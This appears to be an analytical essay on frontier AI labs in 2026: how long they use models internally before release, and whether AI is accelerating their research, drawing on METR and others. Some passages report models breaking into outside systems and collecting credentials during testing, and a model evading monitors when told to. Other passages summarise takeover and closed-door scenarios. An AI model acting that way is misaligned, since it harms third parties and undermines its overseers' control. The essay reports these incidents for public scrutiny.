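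SSI now seems to have reached that stage. In July 2026 it announced a partnership that will give it about ten times as much compute, using Nvidia's newest systems, and Sutskever said it had research "worthy of scaling up". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* estimates Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and says much of it will probably go back to Nvidia to pay for chips. It also reports that SSI has more than 50 employees and that some investors are thought to be pressing for progress toward a product. This suggests that a lab can come under commercial pressure even without customers.

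One of those investors, Gavin Baker, said in August that SSI's first language model was days away, but no launch appears to have followed by early December, and outsiders have nothing to test yet. Globes reports rumours that the model updates its own parameters as it reads. If the rumours are true and the method proves useful, SSI will have succeeded at the kind of research that OpenAI's leaders declined to expand for Tworek, which would be good evidence for staying out of the market.

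### Recursive Superintelligence and DeepSeek

Recursive Superintelligence is a newer start-up that says its purpose is to automate AI research. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, leads it with Tim Rocktäschel, who came from Google DeepMind. It launched in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). The Decoder noted that it had published no technical results at the time. The Next Web (2026) reports that it planned to launch an autonomous training system by mid-year.

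Recursive's first results came with an announcement from Amazon, which has a multi-year, $410 million agreement to supply the company with compute. Recursive's automated system set records on three benchmarks. One was the NanoGPT Speedrun, which people had worked on for two years. It is a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

The speedrun records are an impressive start for a company less than a year old, but they do not show that having no products gives a lab an advantage. The speedrun gives quick feedback and a clear score, and the commercial labs' agents also do best on tasks like that.

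DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, is the best example of a lab doing strong research without much concern for sales. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded the lab and had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its own use. DeepSeek charges low prices for its API and releases the weights of its main models, so anyone can download and run them. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips and estimated that the final run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 in mathematics and coding.

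DeepSeek's R1 showed that a lab with little revenue could get near the frontier quickly. However, OpenAI's o1 had already shown that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort, so DeepSeek faced less uncertainty than OpenAI had. R1's success is therefore stronger evidence that a lab can follow at low cost than that it can lead.

### What can the comparison show?

None of these labs is known to have overtaken the companies that sell the most. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* examines six new labs, including SSI, Ineffable and AMI, and forecasts that three of the six are not on course to reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s. It questions how they can compete when even Google, Meta and xAI have trouble keeping up. Those companies have products and plenty of money, so neither is enough to put a lab ahead.

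The evidence doesn't show that selling nothing makes a lab slow. SSI is two and a half years old and Recursive less than one, while OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. SSI and Recursive also have far less money, and because SSI is secretive, its lack of published results is weak evidence of how much progress it has made. With so few labs to compare, one breakthrough at SSI could reverse the comparison.

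The labs are also linked to one another. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has invested in SSI, and its venture fund co-led Recursive's first funding round. Nvidia has invested in both start-ups. Profits from products and chips therefore pay for some research at labs that sell nothing. Any start-up can also buy Claude Code or Codex and benefit from a rival's product development.

Comparing one lab with itself over time would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI published its work on GPT-3, a language model whose approach much of the industry followed, in May 2020, shortly before it launched its first commercial product. It did not need customers to do important research. But reaching the frontier took far less compute then than it does now, and OpenAI's expenses were small enough for a few backers to fund.

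## How long do labs use a model themselves before selling it?

A start-up that buys a coding agent from a rival lab gets the version on sale, but the lab may already be using a better one. The release gap is the time between when a lab first uses a model internally and when it starts selling that model to the public. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the gap was probably five or six weeks. Anthropic's staff have also spent months using a model that the company never planned to sell.

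### The dates

Labs announce their launches but rarely say when their own staff got access to a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is an exception because it gives the day internal use began. A system card is a lab's description of a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal use but no start date, so the date below is a guess by the software developer Simon Willison. For three newer Anthropic models, The Indian Express lists the months in which training ended. METR learned these months while studying the company's research.

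| Model | First internal use | First customers or partners | General sale | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April | None planned | 6 weeks, to partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not published | 9 June | 9 June | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late July (Willison's guess) | 3 September | Within days | 5 to 6 weeks, if the guess is right |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By mid-July (inference) | None known | None planned | At least 16 weeks by 5 November |
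| Anthropic's Model 3 | Not published; training ended in August–September | None by 5 November | None by 5 November | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Not published; training ended in September–October | None by 5 November | None by 5 November | Unknown |

The inference about Model 2 combines two news articles. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed the model in a risk report covering the period to 15 July. Staff were using it heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*. If they had started by 15 July, they had been using it for at least 16 weeks when METR published its findings on 5 November.

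### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of partners, for defensive security work only, and said it would not put it on general sale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision, and the company had judged the catastrophic risks to be low.

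The public could first buy a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are different models, so the 15 weeks don't show how long staff used either model before its release. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks them, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

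A model also changes between its first internal use and its release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, during monitored internal use, because Anthropic found it hard to test long tasks on networked systems in advance. Staff therefore worked with a more dangerous version than partners received, and Anthropic used part of the six weeks to find and fix the model's faults.

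### GPT-6 Astra

After its models broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It soon concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

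OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use. It then restricted their use for a period before making them more widely available to staff as coding agents. OpenAI encrypted the saved models, monitored all their work with tools, and alerted people who could stop that work. It paused any work that did not meet these rules until the work complied.

Willison (2026) used a chart of OpenAI's spending on coding agents to estimate when internal use began. The median researcher used about $150 of tokens a day into July and about $600 by late August. Willison's "best guess" was that the climb began when staff got the model later released as Astra. That is plausible, though better software around an older model could have had a similar effect. The median also rises only once many researchers spend more, so a few people had probably used Astra earlier, and the gap between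 first internal use and release may be longer than six weeks.

OpenAI gave outsiders access to Astra in stages. On 3 September it launched the model to customers in a programme called Daybreak, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days.

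### Models that Anthropic kept

Labs also use models that they do not intend to sell. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions of its models and that Model 2 was one of these (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Xataka reports in *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* that staff nevertheless relied on Model 2, along with Mythos 5, to write software, generate data and run long-lived agents.

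Xataka also claims that Anthropic thought Model 2 was too powerful to release. That does not fit Anthropic's statement to Axios. Anthropic also found Model 2 no worse aligned than Mythos 5 when it approved the model for internal use. According to SC Media, Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview was. Anthropic may have thought the improvement was too small to justify a launch.

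Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not plan to release the model. Staff used it heavily even though it got less testing than a product would have.

METR's list also includes a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released, so the practice is older than today's coding agents. Because of the codenames, if Anthropic trained Model 3 or Model 4 further and sold it under a product name, outsiders might not know that it was the same model.

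### What makes a lab wait

OpenAI delayed Astra's release to add more safety tests once it saw that the model might reach the Critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also used what it had learned from internal use to prepare the product, releasing Astra with a system that monitors customers' sessions for misaligned behaviour, modelled on the one it used for its own staff.

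Anthropic put off the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express, which cites the company's prospectus. Delaying training postpones internal use and sale equally, so it does not lengthen the release gap. But the lab loses more research time than it would by holding back a finished model, which staff can still use.

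The high cost of running Fable 5 seems to have affected the terms of its release more than the date. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and at launch it planned to include the model in subscriptions only until 22 June. Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, describes using $110 worth of tokens on the first day on a $100-a-month subscription. A lab can give such a model to its own staff well before it has enough chips to include it in millions of subscriptions.

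Fear of imitation is another reason to wait. A rival can cheaply copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the first model's answers, a technique called distillation. Nobody outside a lab can do this to a model that only staff can use. However, Anthropic released Fable 5 with added measures against distillation. Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview "largely" because of the model's hacking abilities, so it may have had other motives that it did not name.

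A lab might also delay selling a model to keep a research lead. It can use the model itself either way, but waiting keeps the model from rivals. In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, criticised Anthropic for using its best model in frontier research while limiting what others could do with Fable 5. Howard suggested that a lab that wants to slow recursive self-improvement should instead stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He thought this would by definition keep the frontier where it was, but a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, which would still advance the frontier.

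The labs have publicly explained holding back Mythos Preview and Astra by citing concerns about hacking, and have not mentioned a lead in research. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed from METR's report details of what was speeding up its research, partly because they were commercially sensitive, ETV Bharat reports. He also feared giving other developers a roadmap.

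### What makes a lab hurry

Around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, so a popular new model can raise sales almost immediately. In the third quarter, the company's revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If releasing a finished model would have raised that by 10%, each week of delay would have cost the company about $130 million in revenue.

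Rivals' launches add to the pressure. When Astra came out, Constellation Research remarked that OpenAI's pace of releases had fallen behind that of its rivals and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI had still taken extra time for testing, but it released Astra before it had finished investigating some of the results. In those tests, it had told the model to evade its monitors, and the model sometimes succeeded.

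Fundraising could also encourage an early launch, since a new model helps a lab impress investors. But a lab can show investors progress without releasing anything. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2 ten weeks before it published its prospectus and did not put the model on sale, so its conduct is not a clear example of fundraising leading to an early launch.

Labs also need to learn how customers react. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on AI development work, which Anthropic withdrew after researchers protested. Anthropic's own staff were less likely to object, because the company was not trying to slow its own research. A restricted release, like the one for Mythos Preview, lets a lab learn how some customers react sooner, but only the kinds of customers it selects.

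### The fear of AI behind closed doors

In April 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Apollo warned that labs might keep their most capable systems to themselves and use them to automate AI research, which could accelerate progress without the public or governments noticing. It was especially concerned that people might lose control of a misaligned system that was helping to build its successors, or that a single company might gain enormous, unchecked power.

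*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published the same month, tells a similar story about an invented company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself and uses it to build Agent-3. In July it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version, to the public. OpenBrain soon has Agent-4, but the public doesn't learn that the model may be misaligned until someone leaks a memo in October.

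Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks while the most capable model in the company's latest public risk report was the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR later reviewed the August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's assessment became public in November, nearly four months after 15 July.

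Models have also caused harm during testing, before customers' safeguards applied. The Indian Express describes exercises of roughly 10 to 34 hours in which four Anthropic models entered other organisations' real systems. The models should not have had internet access, but an outside testing environment allowed it by mistake. In one case an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight.

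In other respects the labs have been more open than Apollo feared or *AI 2027* depicted. Anthropic released Fable 5 on the same day as Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, so the public got more than a "mini" version, though Fable 5 has limits in dangerous fields. OpenAI put its strongest model on sale soon after announcing it. Anthropic itself disclosed Model 2, whereas the public in *AI 2027* had to rely on a leak. Anthropic also let METR investigate its research for 11 weeks.

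This openness has limits. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it does not describe the unreleased models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

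It is too early to say that *AI 2027* was wrong about secrecy, because in its scenario OpenBrain does not withhold Agent-2 until January 2027. thezvi thinks real AI research is several months ahead of the scenario.

### Why public benchmarks can understate what a lab has

Public benchmark scores usually cover models that outsiders can use, so they miss a lab's newest ones. Anthropic had published a figure showing that it was improving at 1.7 times its earlier pace. METR estimated 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

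Labs can also use much more compute with the same model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, loosely guessed that the difference is "like 10,000x". OpenAI's spending figures suggest a smaller difference. In October, its researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 of tokens a day, about 200 times what Willison used on that first day with Fable 5. With that much compute, a researcher can have many agents try different solutions and keep the best one. A benchmark that allows only one attempt would not measure this.

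Safeguards can hide some abilities too. When Fable 5 blocks a request, a customer can have another model answer it automatically. Anthropic can test its models without such safeguards, as it did with a version of Mythos Preview when looking for dangerous abilities in biology.

Many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests had also become too easy to show much about the limits of Mythos Preview. If two models both get nearly every question right, their scores cannot show which would be more useful for a month of research. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on trends across models and on reports from staff, which it considers less reliable.

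According to Infobae, METR warned that Anthropic's benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### Why months are a poor measure of a lab's lead

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for only six weeks before partners did, but the model was a large advance. Anthropic tracks its models with a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. By that measure, the model was about five months ahead. Model 2 stayed inside the company for much longer but was a smaller advance over its predecessor.

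A lab could release its models as promptly as it did in 2024 and still have a larger lead over what the public can use, if its models are improving faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. If so, a three-month delay before release allows as much improvement as a six-month delay once did.

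## Has AI made the labs' own progress faster?

AI has probably made Anthropic's progress faster. Since October 2025, its models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate, and the outside researchers who measured this think AI assistance is the main cause. OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. At both companies, the amount of work AI does has grown much faster than the models have improved.

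### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an automation index that tracks AI's share of its work. The index applies Epoch AI's scale for rating research tasks and labels the levels AL0 to AL5. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development (AL4), meaning it did most of the work while a person supervised. None of the work reached AL5, full autonomy.

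Claude also made most of the ratings. A model can review far more records than a team of people, but it may overrate its own contribution. It may also miss work that leaves no record, such as a conversation that leads two researchers to drop a bad idea.

Even with perfect ratings, the index would not measure the speed of research. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. Projects would then finish 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still spend time supervising.

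OpenAI measures its agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for about three times as many. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agent time per researcher has grown from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays a day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least 16.

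If a researcher has 16 agents work on the same bug and keeps the best fix, OpenAI counts 16 times as much agent work but has only one fix. The company expects progress to lag behind measures like this. It also reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but it had many more chips by then, so agents may not explain all of the increase.

### How METR measured progress at Anthropic

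Finding out whether progress has sped up requires comparing a lab's models over time, including unreleased ones. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. thezvi quotes the assessment at length, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints much of it in German.

Anthropic gave METR its internal models' benchmark scores and the history of its gains in training efficiency. It also shared staff surveys and figures on compute, headcount, code and spending on agents. METR interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with two researchers who specialise in measuring AI's effect on Anthropic's research. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

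Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to do this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the labs, although they give it access to their models. It is hard to say which result would have suited Anthropic best, because a finding of rapid progress might both attract investors and alarm regulators.

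METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index like this has to compare models that took different tests, some of them much harder than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how to do this for an index built from mathematics benchmarks. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. The chance that the model answers the question correctly is

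1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results at once, so a correct answer to a hard question raises a model's estimated ability more than its raw score would suggest. It then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

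METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the old rate was close to the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic has published, the new rate is about 26 points a year.

METR also made a broader estimate based on the interviews and other data as well as the index. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval, presumably because it allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of what models can do. METR's staff did not all agree, but most of those who worked on the project now hold this view.

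METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, thezvi reports. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. These low expectations make it less likely that METR found aללspeedup because it was looking for one.

### Was AI the cause?

A lab can make faster progress without AI assistance, most obviously by training bigger models. METR is confident that bigger models did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more and more compute for training, but it had been doing so before October 2025 too. Compute growth could explain the acceleration only if that growth had also sped up.

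However, METR's published statement covers training compute, and researchers also need chips for experiments. According to the Tom's Hardware estimates, Anthropic spent about five times as much on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Some of the acceleration could come from running more experiments, which customer revenue increasingly funds.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's heavy use of AI, though METR cautioned that the figure was uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

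The 80% applies only to the increase in speed. If Anthropic's old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 1.9 and the increase is 0.9. AI's share of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so without AI the rate would have been 1.18. On this reading, AI makes Anthropic's research 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The true research speedup could be larger, because the calculation assumes that progress without AI would have been at least as fast as before. METR expects diminishing returns in AI research, with each advance taking more effort than the last. If so, progress might have slowed without AI, and preventing that slowdown would count toward the speedup. The calculation also leaves out some help that AI gave researchers before October 2025.

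Anthropic's public statements can sound more cautious than METR's partly because they use these two different comparisons. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's models with their own past and includes every cause, not only AI. A research speedup of 1.6 would fit both statements.

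But METR thought the difference went beyond definitions. After reading the public and private versions of the August report, it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. Anthropic had itself lowered its confidence in the report's assessment, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous contributions. The gains therefore do not depend on recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, and a lab can apparently get a large speedup while people still make the main decisions.

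### What could make METR's estimate wrong

METR gives three reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic may have improved less at other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

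It also gives reasons the estimate might be too low. Some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice. As AI takes over more research tasks, progress could speed up further.

Readers can't weigh these possibilities because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. thezvi takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

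Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat.

### Do other measurements show the same acceleration?

OpenAI has its own internal version of Epoch AI's index. According to the Russian article, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on that version since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. The newer rate is only 17% higher, much less than the near-doubling at Anthropic.

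The two figures make an imperfect before-and-after comparison. They come from different versions of the index, and Epoch's period overlaps with OpenAI's, which would hide part of any recent acceleration. Anthropic may also have sped up more than other labs. Still, if AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress across the industry by mid-2025, the two figures should differ by more.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Anthropic's version of the index put Claude Mythos Preview well above the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's version put it roughly on that trend (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Anthropic's models may have improved most at the skills its version happens to cover.

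Progress also sped up once before, when AI could do much less of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of capability going back to 2022 or 2023. For each one, it fitted eight possible curves to the early data, including a straight line and several that bend upwards, and checked which best predicted the models that came later. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration:

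| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| Length of task that models can complete half the time (METR) | Yes |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| Index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems | No sign of it |

The best explanation across the first three measures was a break between ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning models came out in late 2024. They brought a one-off jump in scores, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Labs were also using more reinforcement learning and giving models more compute to answer each question, and Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes.

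So a new method can speed up progress by as much as METR found at Anthropic, even if people do most of the work of inventing it. This is a reason to be cautious about crediting AI with the latest acceleration. METR's baseline also starts in March 2024, almost a year before Anthropic released its first reasoning model. If progress was slow in those early months, the rate since October 2025 looks faster by comparison.

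WeirdML may show no acceleration because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. But the three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have been steadier in other areas.

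Naam finds that the length of task agents could complete 80% of the time, measured on work that OpenAI's researchers actually gave them, grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted. Four months is a short period, and researchers may have begun to delegate harder tasks. But these are among the tasks agents would have to get better at for AI to speed up OpenAI's research.

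### OpenAI's measure of pre-training

In late November, OpenAI published another series of measurements, this time of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training alone. A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, but nearly all of the gain came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. OpenAI's next internal model is better still.

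The graph appears to show a much sharper acceleration than the 17% from the index, but it covers only one stage of training. Someone who had followed only perplexity would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI made no progress from 2023 to late 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the graph's shape is partly a result of how OpenAI took the measurements, and the company admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

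The series doesn't show what caused the gain either. OpenAI might have used more compute, found better methods or prepared better data, and agents could have helped with any of these. OpenAI's pre-training researchers say they worked out some of their recent ideas with Codex, but people still supplied most of the central ones.

### Why more code doesn't mean as much more research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. OpenAI also reports a severalfold increase over the years before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Code output is the easiest evidence to count that AI has changed research, but it is a poor guide to the pace of progress. Anthropic calls its figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity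 gain".

Part of the problem is Amdahl's law, because researchers do more than write code. Suppose a project takes ten days, of which five go to coding and five to reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, it takes a little over half a day. The other five days remain, so the project takes 5.6 days instead of ten. Research as a whole goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78 times as fast.

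This example assumes that every project needs the same amount of code as before. That can't be right, because researchers who finished 1.78 times as many projects would then merge only 1.78 times as much code, and by Anthropic's figures its staff merged eight times as much. They must now be writing far more code for every hour they spend on other things. If the extra code is useful, 1.78 may be too low an estimate of the speedup. For example, a researcher who can quickly write code for ten experiments might run them all instead of spending a day deciding which one is most promising.

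### What the eightfold rise might imply

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this reasoning to estimate how much more research each person at Anthropic now produces. Kwa begins with four assumptions:

- A new line of code is worth as much as an old one.
- Researchers used to spend half their time coding.
- AI doesn't help with the other half of the job.
- Researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

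Kwa then uses an economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas production function. With coding as half of the job, a researcher's output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. Code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, so output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. More code always raises output, but with diminishing returns. For example, doubling only the code raises output by 41%.

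Kwa found that the answer changes little under different assumptions about how easily extra code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula, and Kwa tried other values as well.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
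| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The results are so close because the amount of code is known. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend most of their day on it, and coding needs to be only 4.8 times faster to produce eight times as much. If code is a poor replacement, they will spend less time on it, so each hour of coding must produce far more. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output rises about eightfold, but not for every increase.

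The first assumption is the weakest. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than the code for a major training run. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the true rise is about 4.4-fold and each researcher produces 1.84 to 2.08 times as much as before.

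Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Researchers may even spend too much time coding because it has become more fun.

However, AI probably also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work just 1.3 times faster, the original estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa estimates that coding agents make each researcher about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

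When a lab's researchers become 2.5 times as productive, its progress speeds up by less than that, because they have no more chips for their experiments. Greenblatt has suggested, as a rough formula, that the pace of research equals labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power of 0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.5-fold rise in productivity makes research 1.66 times as fast, and a 2.83-fold rise makes it 1.77 times as fast. (The 1.77 is close to the 1.78 in the ten-day example only by coincidence.) To double the pace of research, AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as productive.

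Kwa's central estimate therefore implies a research speedup of about 1.6 or 1.7, almost the same as METR's benchmark data implies. One calculation starts from lines of code and the other from test scores, so their agreement is some reason for confidence. It is not a strong reason, because Kwa's figures describe the spring and METR's describe October, and small changes to either set of assumptions would make the estimates differ.

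### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In a March 2026 company survey, the median answer was that AI had raised a person's output fourfold. By October, staff using the most capable internal model put the gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

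The October figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

It also isn't clear what people mean by such an answer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one precise meaning for the fourfold figure. Suppose Anthropic could give up all AI assistance and in return have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings, thinking and writing. If AI makes its staff four times as productive, the company should value the two options equally. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

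The twelvefold figure looks even less likely by this standard. If AI made each member of a team twelve times as productive, the team could lose about 92% of its people and still do as much as the full team without AI. But in OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. The companies and the questions differ, and a shortage of chips may limit what people can do with more help. Even so, the gap is too large for both answers to measure the same thing accurately.

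Greenblatt's formula supports the same conclusion. It implies that if everyone at Anthropic were truly twelve times as productive, research would go almost four times as fast even without more chips. METR's benchmark data do not support a speedup that large. Staff were more likely thinking of tasks that AI does well. Someone who finishes a day's debugging in 40 minutes has sped up that task twelvefold, even if the rest of the week went much as before.

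In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on staff surveys. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and doubted that people could estimate such effects accurately.

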